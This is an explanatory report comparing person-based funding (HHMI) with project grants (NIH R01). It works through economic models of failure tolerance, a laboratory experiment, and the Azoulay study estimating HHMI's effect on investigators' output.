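# Funding people or funding projects in science, and what the choice implies for delegating research to AI

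## What it means to fund a person or a project

Scientists pay for most of their research with money they compete for, and funders award it in two main ways. A project grant pays for a specific piece of research with stated aims and a fixed term. Person-based funding goes to a scientist mainly for their record and promise, and the scientist may spend it on work of their choosing. In the United States, the usual example of a project grant is the R01, the standard grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research. The usual example of person-based funding is the investigator program of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit that gives scientists renewable appointments of several years. Scientists and economists disagree about which approach produces better research, and the question is hard to settle partly because the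 two overlap in practice.

Mario Capecchi's 1980 application to NIH is a good example of the overlap. Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, had been injecting DNA into the nuclei of mammalian cells with fine glass needles. He noticed that the injected copies always joined head to tail, and he traced this to homologous recombination, the process by which cells exchange DNA between two matching sequences. If he could get a cell to make the same exchange between injected DNA and its own chromosome, he could alter any gene he chose. He asked NIH for money to find out whether this method, called gene targeting, could work.

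Capecchi's NIH application contained three projects. According to *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), the reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but unanimously opposed the third, gene targeting, because they thought the injected DNA had almost no chance of finding its match. NIH funded the grant but strongly recommended that he drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it and, according to the DNA Learning Center's *Biography 41*, diverted money to it from his other projects. By 1984 he had shown that the method worked in cultured cells. When he applied again, he recalls in *Gene Targeting*, the new critique began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for the work.

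So an award that NIH made on the strength of two projects also paid for a third that its reviewers had advised against. Scientists often spend project money on the work they want to do. But Capecchi later called the decision a big gamble, because he would have lost his NIH funding without strong data by the end of the term. People also tell this story because he succeeded and won a Nobel Prize, and they are less likely to hear from scientists who diverted grant money into work that failed.

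Both funders could claim credit for Capecchi's Nobel Prize. In *NIH Grantees Win 2007 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, NIH's director, Zerhouni (2007), called him a long-time NIH grantee, while HHMI (2007) announced that an HHMI investigator had won. In his Nobel autobiography, *Mario R. Capecchi*, Capecchi gives some of the credit to his move from Harvard to Utah, which he writes gave him "the luxury to pursue long-term projects."

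José Luis Ricón, of the blog Nintil, treats the two kinds of funding as ends of a scale. At the project end, a scientist promises a deliverable that is roughly known to be achievable, and the funder stops paying if the work misses its goals. At the person end, a scientist gets all the staff and equipment they need, for life, and answers to nobody. No large funder sits at either end. Ricón guesses that NIH might be 80 percent projects and 20 percent people, and HHMI 30 percent projects and 70 percent people.

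### How scientists apply, and how they keep the money

To apply for an R01, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the laboratory and is responsible for its grants, writes a research plan, a budget and a plan for sharing data, and the university submits the package. On its page *Research Project (R01)*, NIH describes the grant as support for a "discrete, specified, circumscribed project." New applications are due in February, June and October. A panel of scientists, known as a study section, judges scientific merit, and an advisory council then considers the application. On the timetable in NIH's current general call, a project can start no sooner than nine or ten months after the deadline.

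Azoulay and colleagues write that study sections often want substantial preliminary evidence before they will back a project, and that scientists respond by resubmitting and filing more applications. When an award runs out, the scientist competes for another period of funding. In theory, a researcher could run a twenty-year program on one R01 by renewing it repeatedly, but Ricón, on Nintil, puts the chance of renewal at about 30 percent to begin with.

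HHMI asks for shorter applications, and asks for them less often. It holds its investigator competition every five years, and the next one opens in September 2027, according to UC Davis Health. Universities used to nominate candidates, but by 2019 scientists could apply directly, according to *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigator Program competition now open*, a notice in the University of Wisconsin newsletter eCALS. Applicants submit a résumé and a broad summary of their intended research, which Ricón puts at about 3,000 words, while sample R01 applications are more than five times as long. Winners become HHMI employees and keep their laboratories at their home universities.

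When an investigator's term ends, a panel assesses the investigator and HHMI's scientific leadership then decides on renewal, according to UT Dallas' *Investigator Program*. At the time of the study by Azoulay and colleagues, the investigator submitted five papers from the previous five years with a short proposal, then defended the work in person. The review took six weeks. According to figures on Nintil, more than 80 percent of reviews end in renewal, and the median investigator stays for 16 years.

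### Five features that usually come together

An R01 and an HHMI appointment differ in at least five ways, so "people or projects" is more than a single choice. Their current terms compare as follows.

| Feature | Typical R01 | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers judge | A written plan, and the investigator's fitness to carry it out | Mainly the scientist's record, with a short outline of future work |
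| Length | One to five years; renewal by competing again | Seven years; renewal without limit, subject to review |
| Tolerance of early failure | Funding stops if renewal fails | Two more years of salary and laboratory budget after a failed review |
| Freedom to change direction | Narrow on paper, wider in practice | Wide |
| Amount of money | No general cap; simplified budgets up to $250,000 a year in direct costs | About $11 million over seven years, including salary, benefits and equipment |

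The division between judging people and judging projects is less clear-cut than the table suggests. NIH ties the R01 to a named investigator's interests and competencies, so reviewers weigh the person as well as the plan. HHMI's jury has looked for a "big hit" that the scientist published without a former mentor as a coauthor. It also treated NIH grants as a sign that the candidate could manage a laboratory. HHMI, the best-known funder of people, was therefore relying partly on NIH's judgments of projects.

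The gap in length is also smaller than it first appears. HHMI's standard term was five years in 2014 (The Cancer Letter, *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Seeks up to 25 New Researchers*) and has since risen to seven. By Ricón's count, fewer than one R01 in ten runs for three years or less. The difference between five years and seven is small, and what happens at the end of the term matters more.

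HHMI is unusually generous to scientists who fail a review. Under its *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, they keep full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget for two more years, and can carry forward up to $500,000 of unspent money. An investigator who has passed at least two reviews can ask for a phase-out of up to five years in place of the next review. This is failure tolerance, a funder's commitment not to cut support because early results are poor. There is a formal economic argument that it encourages scientists to try unproven approaches.

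HHMI advertises the freedom to change direction. Erin O'Shea of HHMI told The Cancer Letter that its flexibility makes it easier for people to move into new scientific areas. R01 holders have some of this freedom too because, as Ricón points out, researchers have commonly done part of the proposed work before they apply, and they spend part of the grant on other things. But an HHMI investigator can do openly what Capecchi did against advice.

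Funding amounts are the hardest feature to compare. According to the University of Utah's guidance, applicants request R01 budgets of up to $250,000 a year in modules of $25,000. Larger requests need a detailed budget, and applicants must talk to NIH staff before requesting $500,000 or more. Harvard Medical School reports the $11 million figure for HHMI, which works out at nearly $1.6 million a year. That sum includes the scientist's whole salary and equipment, whereas the R01 figures leave out the overhead that NIH pays to the university, so the true ratio is smaller than it looks. A scientist can also have both kinds of funding, as Feng Zhang did when he received R01s in 2019 and 2020 after becoming an HHMI investigator in 2018.

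### The arguments on each side

The case for funding people rests largely on doubts about whether anyone can rank plans. The American biologist Ronald Germain made it in the journal *Cell* in 2015, and the Australian biologist Merlin Crossley set it out for a wider audience (Crossley (2015), in *Science funding should go to people, not projects*). They argue that most proposals that reach a panel contain decent ideas but are too different to compare easily. Panels disagree about which ideas are brilliant, so they fall back on how solid the preliminary data are. Applicants therefore learn to propose work they have nearly finished, and senior scientists with big teams benefit because they have more data. Germain would rank applicants on their CVs, which panels tend to agree about, and fund the best for five to seven years. Reviewers would then continue, expand or reduce the funding.

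Reviewers can tell stronger applications from weaker ones to some degree. Tracy Vence, reporting in *The Scientist* (Vence, in *Week in Review*), describes an analysis of more than 130,000 funded NIH proposals in which better review scores went with more papers, citations and patents. But the analysis covers only funded proposals, so it cannot show what the rejected ones would have produced. An average over so many grants also doesn't settle whether panels are bad at recognizing the rare long shot, which is what critics like Germain worry about most.

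Another complaint is that applications eat research time. Navascués and Budroni (2018), in *Theoretical research without projects*, press this hardest, for theoretical fields such as mathematics and theoretical physics. Funders ask theorists how they intend to prove a theorem, and the honest answer is that they don't know, because if they did they would have proved it already. The proposal becomes a fantasy that costs months and has no value to anyone afterwards. Their alternative drops proposals altogether. If an agency has a budget $X$ for the next round, and research unit $i$ produced a measured output $g_i$ in the last one, the unit receives

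$$x_i = X\,\frac{g_i}{\sum_j g_j}$$

When funding is proportional to output, a group that produces a fifth of the output gets a fifth of the money. One analysis shows that under certain assumptions, including diminishing returns to extra funding, rules like this will often bring total output close to the maximum. It also shows that schemes which favor previously funded scientists over others with equal results can produce an arbitrarily small fraction of that maximum. This should concern anyone who wants to fund people by renewing the same people.

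The scheme needs an agreed measure of scientific output, and Navascués and Budroni leave that problem open. It would also have put Capecchi at a disadvantage in 1982, when he was two years into a risky project that had not yet succeeded. Judging people on recent output can allow as little time for results as judging projects does. Funders can also support people without judging them. John Ioannidis, in a 2011 article that Nintil cites, considered giving out money by lottery or funding everybody.

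Supporters of project grants argue first that the grants make researchers accountable. NIH lists public accountability among the goals of its general R01 call, and a written plan gives the public something to compare the results with. In practice this check is weak. Navascués and Budroni say that evaluators, being researchers themselves, almost always approve final reports, even though theorists' results rarely match their stated goals. R01 researchers are held accountable mainly when they compete for renewal.

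Openness to unknown applicants is a stronger argument, in my view of the evidence the strongest on this side.

NIH invites anyone with the skills, knowledge and resources to apply for an R01 through their institution, and it gives special consideration to early-stage investigators. One R01 program for them supports those changing research direction without preliminary data. HHMI asks for at least seven years in an independent faculty post. Crossley favors funding people, but he concedes that Germain's idea will make people nervous if they have good ideas but no record yet, and he wants separate support for them.

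Judging the person also invites judgments that have little to do with science. Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences program for over 20 years, advised his officers to visit scientists at home and talk about their families. In notes that Ricón quotes on Nintil, Weaver describes a man who was almost surely the world's best expert on the genetics of oak trees but had no job because he swore violently and didn't bathe. A private foundation can work this way, but a public agency has to explain its decisions to legislators. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that funding projects makes those decisions more impersonal and so easier to defend before Congress. NIH must also spread its money across many institutions, including less famous ones.

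In a mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early, which is a further argument for funding projects. Ricón objects that the model takes the pool of projects as given. Scientists propose what they expect funders to support, and few will propose a slow, risky project to a funder known for stopping projects early.

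Both sides argue about several features at once. Germain's plan would change what panels judge, lengthen the funding and free scientists to choose their work. The schemes that researchers have compared with project grants also combine such changes, and the comparison of HHMI investigators with NIH grantees involves all five features as well as a different set of scientists. Funders could change these features separately. For example, NIH could add a two-year phase-out to the R01 and still judge plans, and a foundation could choose people on their records but fund them for only three years. Until funders try such combinations, it will be unclear whether a better result under person-based funding comes from the freedom, the funder's patience or the larger budget.

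## Why tolerating early failure might encourage exploration

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) gives a formal economic argument for one of these features, the funder's patience. The paper is mainly about companies that want their managers to try new things, though it also uses academic tenure as an example. Below, the funder takes the role of the employer and the researcher takes the role of the manager.

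Manso studies the choice between exploration (trying an unproven approach) and exploitation (continuing with one known to work). Economists call this a bandit problem and compare it to a gambler deciding whether to keep playing a familiar slot machine or try another. Manso adds a second person, who pays the gambler but can't see which machine the gambler is playing.

### How the model works

The model has two periods, and in each the researcher's work either succeeds or fails. The researcher can use a known method, which succeeds with probability $p_1$, or an untested method, whose probability of success $p_2$ nobody knows. The researcher can also shirk, which takes no effort and succeeds least often. Everyone starts with the same average estimate of the untested method, $E[p_2]$, and only trying it gives them any more information. A success raises the estimate to $E[p_2 \mid S]$ and a failure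 lowers it. Manso assumes that

$$E[p_2] < p_1 < E[p_2 \mid S]$$

so the untested method looks worse than the known one at first, but a single success makes it look better.

Only two plans matter. A researcher who exploits uses the known method twice. A researcher who explores tries the new method, keeps it if it succeeds, and goes back to the known method if it fails. Exploring produces more successes on average when

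$$E[p_2] \ge p_1 - \frac{p_1\,(E[p_2 \mid S] - p_1)}{1 + (E[p_2 \mid S] - p_1)}$$

The fraction on the right is the drop in early success that is worth accepting for the information.

A researcher working alone would pick the better plan. A funder sees only successes and failures, so it can't tell whether a researcher failed because they tried something bold or because they didn't work hard. It therefore announces in advance what it will pay for each sequence of results, and the researcher chooses the plan that pays best after accounting for effort. Payments can't fall below zero.

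If the funder wants researchers to use the known method, it can use ordinary performance pay, with a payment for each success and nothing for failure. If it wants exploration, it does best to pay nothing for an early success on its own, because the known method is more likely to produce one. The second result is more informative, since a researcher who has found a good new method will usually succeed again. The funder also pays for a late success that follows an early failure, so that the researcher keeps working after failing. A researcher who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than a researcher who succeeds and then fails.

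Tolerating early failure only works if the funder can commit to the second period at the start. If it offers one period at a time, paying for early success steers the researcher toward the known method, while paying for early failure encourages shirking, the surest way to fail. Manso shows that when the new method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will get anyone to try it. When short contracts can get the researcher to try it, they cost more than one long contract.

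In Manso's model, the threat of losing funding stops researchers from shirking but also pushes them toward known methods, because a failure could end their funding. If playing safe is the main problem, the funder should promise to keep people on even when dropping them would be cheaper at that point. If shirking is the main problem, the funder should drop people more readily. The case for job security therefore assumes that researchers are more likely to play safe than to shirk.

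Feedback matters because the researcher has to know how the first attempt went before deciding whether to continue. If the funder is the better judge of results, it has to share its judgment. For routine work, however, Manso finds that the funder does best by giving no feedback. Scientists can normally see that an experiment has failed, so feedback probably matters most when they are unsure how much a result is worth.

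Promises to tolerate failure can be hard to believe. Manso describes a Bank of America team that tested new services in 25 branches, with a target failure rate of 30 percent. In its first year, only 10 percent of its tests failed. The team's leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

### A worked example

This example uses numbers made up for this report, not Manso's. A known method succeeds 60 percent of the time. A new method has a 50 percent chance of being good. If it is good, it succeeds 95 percent of the time, and if it isn't, it never succeeds. Its first try therefore has a 47.5 percent chance of success, but one success would prove that the method is good.

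A researcher who uses the known method twice can expect 1.20 successes. One who explores can expect 0.475 in the first period. If the first try works, the researcher carries on and expects another 0.95, and if it fails, the researcher goes back to the known method and expects 0.6:

$$0.475 + (0.475 \times 0.95) + (0.525 \times 0.6) \approx 1.24$$

Suppose the funder stops paying after a first-period failure. The known method yields $0.6 + (0.6 \times 0.6) = 0.96$. Exploring yields $0.475 + (0.475 \times 0.95) \approx 0.93$, because a researcher whose first try fails cannot return to the known method.

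| Expected successes over two periods | Funding continues after a first failure | Funding ends after a first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use the known method | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| Explore | 1.24 | 0.93 |

A researcher who wants as many successes as possible will explore for the patient funder and play safe for the strict one.

The difference is small and holds only for a narrow range of methods. If the chance that the new method is good is below about 47 percent, the researcher plays safe under both funders, and if it is above about 52 percent, the researcher explores under both. More time makes exploring more attractive, and with three periods it yields an average of 2.01 successes, against 1.80 for playing safe. At even odds, the researcher would then explore even if the funder still stopped paying after a first-period failure, because a success would lead to two more good periods. Surveys have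 asked scientists whether they would use longer grants this way.

Manso's formulas also give the cheapest payments for this example. Suppose a period of real work takes the researcher one unit of effort with either method, and a shirker succeeds 20 percent of the time.

| Results | Pay that gets the researcher to use the known method | Pay that gets the researcher to explore |
|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 5.8 | 4.3 |
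| Success, then failure | 3.3 | 0 |
| Failure, then success | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two failures | 0 | 0 |

Neither scheme pays a researcher who fails twice. Tolerance here means only that a researcher who fails early can still earn the later reward. The funder would pay for failure itself only if the new method took more than one and a half times as much effort as the known one. The payment would then make sense because a first failure is evidence of exploration, since explorers fail on their first try 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for cautious researchers.

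The model shows how a funder can encourage exploration, but not whether it should. In the numbers behind Manso's charts, exploring yields 0.86 successes on average and the known method yields 1.00. The model also counts every success as equal. NIH reviewers gave Capecchi's gene targeting almost no chance of working, and at those odds nobody in Manso's example would try it. The argument for backing Capecchi was that success would be worth far more than another routine paper. Manso accepts that if a new method could produce a very large early success, the funder might reward that success directly.

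### A laboratory test

Several studies of companies fit the theory. Manso cites one that found more innovation in start-ups whose investors tolerated failure. But tolerant investors may also pick different start-ups. To avoid this problem, Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, randomly assigned pay schemes in a laboratory at Harvard Business School.

Each of the study's 379 participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, its price, and the lemonade's color, sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, where customers wanted a very different product. Participants could adjust the old recipe for small gains or move the stand and start again, which usually meant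 poor profits at first.

The schemes differed only in how people earned their money, which the experimenters counted in francs worth one cent each.

| Pay scheme | People | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 francs per period | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 only | 47 | 82% | 80% |
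| The same, but the game ends after period 10 if profits are under 800 francs | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with 250 francs for anyone whose game ends early | 78 | 59% | 65% |

The third scheme is modeled on Manso's theory, since it doesn't penalize early failure and rewards late success. It produced the highest average profit, 111 francs per period, against 102 for the fixed wage and 96 for ordinary performance pay. Even in the ten unpaid periods, people on this scheme spent longer on their decisions than people on the fixed wage. Over the whole game, 82 percent of them kept careful notes, against 55 percent of those on the fixed wage. People on the fixed wage explored fairly often but less systematically.

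The termination results need careful reading because the comparison of final locations leaves out people whose game ended early, 18 percent of one group and 27 percent of the other. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's choices after ten periods, the threat of termination still reduced the number who found the school, but the advantage of the 250-franc payment was no longer statistically significant. People could also reach the 800-franc threshold without exploring. A threshold that only explorers could reach might have had the opposite effect.

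Ederer and Manso checked whether people had simply taken the pay scheme as a hint about the right answer. They showed 70 people both the second and third schemes, then used a die roll to choose which one applied to each person. Of those assigned the tolerant scheme, 69 percent ended at the school, compared with 39 percent of the others.

A second experiment, with 30 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, came closer to the worked example. Participants looked for gold in one of two mountains or stayed at home. One mountain paid out half the time. The other paid out either always or never, and the experimenters varied the chance that it always did. When that chance was 35 percent, 24 of the 30 tried the uncertain mountain first under the tolerant scheme, compared with 9 under ordinary performance pay. The person paying them would also have earned slightly more under the tolerant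 scheme, 91 against 87. When the chance was 5 percent, more than half of the participants stayed at home in the first period under the tolerant scheme, and the payer's expected profit was 59, against 76 under ordinary performance pay.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the scheme itself changed behavior. But the sessions lasted about an hour and paid $24 on average, and the designers made sure exploring would pay off. A scientist deciding whether to spend three years on a long shot has more to lose and knows much less about the odds. The AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, lists a replication of the lemonade study as under way.

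### Noisy results and control over the agenda

Bengt Holmström had reached a similar conclusion about failure by another route. In Holmström (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, the problem is luck. A result depends on the researcher's effort plus chance, and the funder can't separate them. Paying a larger share of the result encourages effort, but it also exposes a researcher who dislikes risk to more bad luck. In his simplest version the best share is

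$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + r k \sigma^2}$$

where $r$ is the researcher's dislike of risk, $k$ measures how costly effort is, and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of chance in the result. If $rk$ equals 1, raising $\sigma^2$ from 1 to 9 cuts the best share from a half to a tenth. Innovative work involves a lot of chance, so a good contract ties pay only weakly to its results.

Holmström adds that weaker rewards reduce effort, so the funder should watch the work more closely to compensate, although he concedes that it can't always make good use of what it sees. Person-based funders like HHMI, however, usually combine tolerance for early failure with light supervision. If Holmström is right, these funders are relying on having chosen people who will work hard anyway.

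He also argues against mixing work that is easy to measure with work that is hard to measure. If a funder rewards the measurable work strongly, people neglect the rest, and if it rewards both weakly, the measurable work suffers. A laboratory faces this problem when it owes its funder a steady count of papers and also hopes to make a discovery. He found that the more alternatives people have, the more it costs to get them to work on a particular project. That favors the narrow project grant, provided the funder knows which project it wants.

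*Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) gives a reason to let scientists choose what to work on in the early stages of research. In its model, a line of research is a series of steps that pays off only at the end, and scientists will accept lower pay in return for control over their agenda. A company can direct them to the step that matters but has to pay them more. A university promises not to interfere, so it can pay them less, though some will work on things that don't advance the line. Early on, when most lines will fail before the last step, the expected payoff is small, so low wages matter more than focus. Near the end, the expected payoff is large enough to justify paying more to direct the work.

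For funders, this suggests backing people while a field is young and projects once the remaining steps are clear. The fit is loose, because the model's saving comes from scientists' wages, while much of a research grant pays for staff and equipment, which cost the same whoever sets the agenda. Freedom in this model lowers wages, whereas in Manso's model patience is part of how a funder designs rewards to get a particular kind of work.

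### Why rewards for hard work can discourage risk

Kevin Gross, a statistician, and Carl Bergstrom, a biologist, are less hopeful about designing rewards that tolerate failure. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) models scientists as a group that decides how to reward its members with jobs, money and prestige. The group can see what a member publishes, but not how hard the member worked or how risky the project was. When a project produces nothing, the group can't tell whether the scientist took a risk or didn't work hard. To get people to work, it has to give bigger rewards to those who publish than to those who don't, and that penalizes anyone whose risky project fails.

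The group could restore the balance by rewarding major discoveries very generously. But scientists don't like to risk their livelihoods, and most prefer a more even spread of rewards, so they settle for rules that protect them better and produce safer science. In a numerical example by Gross and Bergstrom, riskier projects are less likely to produce a publishable result, but the results that are published are more valuable on average. The most productive choice is a project with an even chance of failure, which yields 0.25 units of scientific value per scientist. Under the rules that scientists would choose for themselves, the yield is about 0.203, almost a fifth lower. Gross and Bergstrom prove that these rules always reduce risk-taking when effort affects only the chance of publishing. For the more realistic case, where effort also improves the quality of what scientists publish, they offer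 a second example and an intuition but no proof.

Gross and Bergstrom name Manso's study as the closest to theirs. In both models, failure is ambiguous, rewarding ordinary success pushes people toward safe work, and a funder that wants risk has to offer a large reward for something only risk-takers are likely to achieve. In both, the problem arises because nobody can see what the researcher does. Gross and Bergstrom show that if the scientific community could observe effort, it could pay everyone the same whatever their results, and people would choose the most productive level of risk. Manso likewise finds that a funder who could see exactly what researchers did would not need to base pay on results.

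The two models differ on what a funder can do about it. Manso's researcher works for two periods, so later results can help the funder tell whether an early failure came from boldness or laziness. Gross and Bergstrom's scientist does a single study and has no later record, though they acknowledge that real scientists build up a portfolio and a reputation. Their scientists also dislike risk to their income, which makes generous rewards for rare success more costly, whereas Manso's researcher cares only about average income. Manso lets the funder set the terms, but Gross and Bergstrom doubt that science can have such an authority, because anyone judging discoveries would have to rely on the scientists' own opinions.

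A funder with its own money and a long horizon falls between the two models. It can promise seven years of support, as HHMI does, but it can't control how universities and journals treat a researcher who has no results from those years. Gross and Bergstrom think the usual practice, in which funders call for risky research and then ask applicants what their last grant produced, may be a reasonable compromise for a community that can verify only outputs.

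All of this assumes that science would benefit from more risk. In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Stephen Curry of the Research on Research Institute says he isn't sure that scientists who take greater risks make more important discoveries, but that he hasn't looked closely at the evidence.

### Whom to fund, and what failure costs

A funder that keeps supporting someone after a failure has less to give to the next applicant. Manso's equations can account for this by including a replacement's output in the funder's revenue after a dismissal, but he doesn't estimate that output. In the worked example, patience raises output from 1.20 successes to 1.24 if the replacement would also use the known method. If the replacement succeeded 70 percent of the time, the strict funder would also get $0.6 + (0.6 \times 0.6) + (0.4 \times 0.7) = 1.24$, and patience would have no advantage. NIH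 turns away many good applicants, so it has a stronger reason to be strict than a funder with few candidates it trusts.

The models also don't cover how to choose people. Gross and Bergstrom assume that all scientists are alike. Manso considers a single researcher and leaves for later the question of how to attract creative workers without also attracting conventional ones and shirkers. This is a serious gap for person-based funding, because a promise of seven years without penalties would appeal to both bold and idle researchers, and the funder has to use their records to tell them apart.

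If scientists with patient funding produce more original work, the funding may have changed what they did (a treatment effect), or the funder may have picked scientists who would have done such work anyway (a selection effect). Ederer and Manso avoided this problem by assigning people to schemes at random, but funders don't do that. The best-known field test of Manso's theory is HHMI, which chooses its investigators with great care.

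## HHMI investigators compared with NIH grantees

On Nintil, Ricón counts 32 Nobel Prizes for about 250 HHMI investigators and 163 for perhaps 300,000 NIH-funded researchers, which gives HHMI more than 200 times as many per person. This ratio is rough because he assumes that both groups have always been their present size. The bigger problem is that HHMI appoints scientists who have already done outstanding work, and many of them might have won without its help. A fairer comparison would use NIH-funded scientists whose records looked about as good when HHMI made its choice.

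Azoulay and colleagues attempted this comparison in *Incentives and Creativity*, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011. They estimated that HHMI support raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent, and of papers in the top 1 percent by citations by about 97 percent. An essay that Ricón quotes, *We Need a New Science of Progress*, says the grants made scientists "96 percent more likely to produce breakthrough work." But the estimate is for the number of highly cited papers, and another method in the same study puts the increase at 44 percent.

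### The two groups

The HHMI group consists of 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in 1993, 1994 and 1995. Azoulay and colleagues left out three others who resigned. One took a senior university post, which HHMI's rules don't allow, and another moved to an institution with no link to HHMI. The third wanted to change universities during the first term, and HHMI makes investigators resign in that case so that universities don't bid for them.

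At the time, universities still nominated the candidates, and HHMI limited each university to a few nominations. A jury cut the list down by visible achievements, then looked closely at the credentials and plans of those who remained. Academic rank set the length of the first term. The assistant professors, 15 percent of the group, got three years, another 70 percent got five, and the full professors got seven. Because term length depended on rank, comparing these terms can't isolate the effect of length.

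Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes from five charitable programs (Pew, Searle, Beckman, Packard and Rita Allen). These were one-time awards worth about a third of a typical R01, so the winners still had to compete for NIH money to keep a laboratory going. A Pew prize, for example, paid $60,000 a year for four years. The scientists HHMI nearly appointed would have been the natural comparison group, but Azoulay and colleagues had no information on them. They also could not compare people just above and just below a passing score, because the jury gave letter grades and the standard varied with the quality of the nominees.

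The prize juries, like HHMI's, judged people rather than projects, but they chose scientists in their first two years of running a laboratory, when it is hard to separate a scientist's work from a former mentor's. HHMI most often appointed people who were about to come up for tenure, so its jury had several more years of evidence.

| Average per scientist | HHMI investigators (73) | Prize winners (393) |
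|---|---|---|
| Year of highest degree | 1984 | 1984 |
| Women | 37% | 20% |
| Papers at the start | 32.7 | 24.8 |
| Papers in the top 1% at the start | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| NIH funding at the start | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Papers over the career | 95.5 | 65.0 |
| Papers in the top 1% over the career | 21.0 | 7.9 |
| NIH funding over the career | $4.3 million | $5.2 million |
| Elected to the National Academy of Sciences | 33% | 4% |

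A paper in the top 1 percent has more citations than 99 percent of life-science papers from the same year. Papers are compared within a year because older papers have had longer to collect citations. A paper from 1980 needed 98 citations to reach the top 5 percent, while a paper from 2000 needed 57.

Before receiving any HHMI funding, the HHMI group already had more than twice as many papers in the top 1 percent as the prize winners. HHMI investigators also continued to receive NIH money, and their career total was about 83 percent of the prize winners'. The study therefore compares scientists who had both HHMI and NIH funding with scientists who relied mainly on NIH. Each group includes one Nobel laureate.

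### How patient HHMI was in practice

A funder might promise the patience that Manso recommends and still drop people who publish little, so Azoulay and colleagues checked what HHMI did.

Of 71 investigators, 11 did not continue after the first review, and 17 of the remaining 60 lost their appointments at the second. Only 43 of the 71, about 61 percent, got through both, so their positions were less secure than Ricón's figure that more than 80 percent of reviews end in renewal might suggest.

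At the first review, investigators who had published more papers, or more highly cited ones, were not detectably more likely to be renewed. Only 11 investigators left at that review, too few to tell from the data what the reviewers cared about. Investigators told Azoulay and colleagues that the panel mainly wanted to see that they had taken on new projects with uncertain payoffs. At the second review, each extra paper from the previous term was associated with a 2.4-percentage-point higher chance of renewal, and each extra paper in the top 1 percent by citations with a 5.3-point higher chance.

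Other parts of the process also favored a few important results over a steady supply of papers. Investigators published 29 papers on average in the five years after appointment, but the panel read only the five they chose. HHMI recruited eminent outside reviewers, and investigators got further criticism at annual scientific meetings. NIH gave grantees no meaningful feedback between applications.

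Patience is only part of what HHMI offers, so Azoulay and colleagues extended Manso's model to cover the freedom to change course. In their version, a researcher with a project grant must pick one method and use it in both periods. A researcher with person-based funding can try the new method and go back to the known one if it fails. Suppose $c$ is how much more the new method costs the researcher in effort or enjoyment, measured in successes. The researcher with a project grant explores only if

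$$E[p_2] - p_1 \ge c$$

The researcher who is free to switch explores if

$$E[p_2] - p_1 + E[p_2]\,(E[p_2 \mid S] - p_1) \ge (1 + E[p_2])\,c$$

The new method looks worse than the known one at the start, so the left side of the project-grant condition is negative. A researcher on a project grant will therefore explore only if they prefer the new method for its own sake. In the made-up example from the discussion of Manso's model, a researcher can expect 1.20 successes with the known method and 0.95 if they have to stay with the new one. If they can switch back, they can expect 1.24 from trying the new method first.

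This extension assumes that NIH grantees spend their grants on the projects described. For scientists who spend the money on other work, as Capecchi did, the difference is smaller than the equations imply.

### Adjusting for the head start

Azoulay and colleagues used propensity weighting to make the groups more alike. They first estimated each scientist's chance of becoming an HHMI investigator from observable traits, including gender, degree, type of laboratory, NIH funding and papers published as head of a laboratory. Each extra paper in the top 1 percent raised the chance by about 3 percentage points, and being a woman raised it by about 12. NIH funding made no difference, although HHMI's jury was supposed to value it as a sign of good management.

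They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators. If $p$ is a prize winner's estimated chance of appointment, one version of the weight is

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A prize winner with a 50 percent chance of appointment gets a weight of 1, one with a 75 percent chance gets 3, and one with a 10 percent chance gets about one-ninth. After weighting, the prize winners should have much the same record as the HHMI investigators. Azoulay and colleagues dropped four investigators whose records had no match among the prize winners. They also dropped 45 prize winners with almost no chance of appointment, mostly because they hadn't published a high-impact paper as head of a laboratory. This left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

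Weighting corrects only for the characteristics on the list. If HHMI's jury noticed something else that predicts success, such as an unusually good idea described in an interview, the weighted groups will still differ. Azoulay and colleagues concede that many readers will doubt that their list was complete.

Their other method, difference-in-differences, compares each scientist with their own past. The averages in the table above can illustrate this roughly. Subtracting the starting figures from the career totals gives the number of later papers. HHMI investigators had 8.5 papers in the top 1 percent before and 12.5 after, an increase of 48 percent. Prize winners went from 3.7 to 4.2, an increase of 14 percent. Relative to prize winners, HHMI investigators' output therefore rose by about 30 percent ($1.48 / 1.14 \approx 1.30$). Azoulay and colleagues also account for age and calendar year,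 and estimate 44 percent.

Comparing people with their own past removes any fixed advantage, such as intelligence or persistence, but it assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path without HHMI. Azoulay and colleagues doubted this because HHMI investigators had been unusually productive in the years just before their appointment. They therefore preferred to combine the two approaches, comparing the change among HHMI investigators with the change among the weighted prize winners.

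### What happened after appointment

The estimated increase depends heavily on the method.

| Papers by HHMI investigators, relative to prize winners | No weighting | Weighted | Difference-in-differences | Weighted difference-in-differences (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | +52% | +25% | +19% | +39% |
| Top 25% by citations | +67% | +36% | +24% | +31% |
| Top 5% | +108% | +67% | +34% | +55% |
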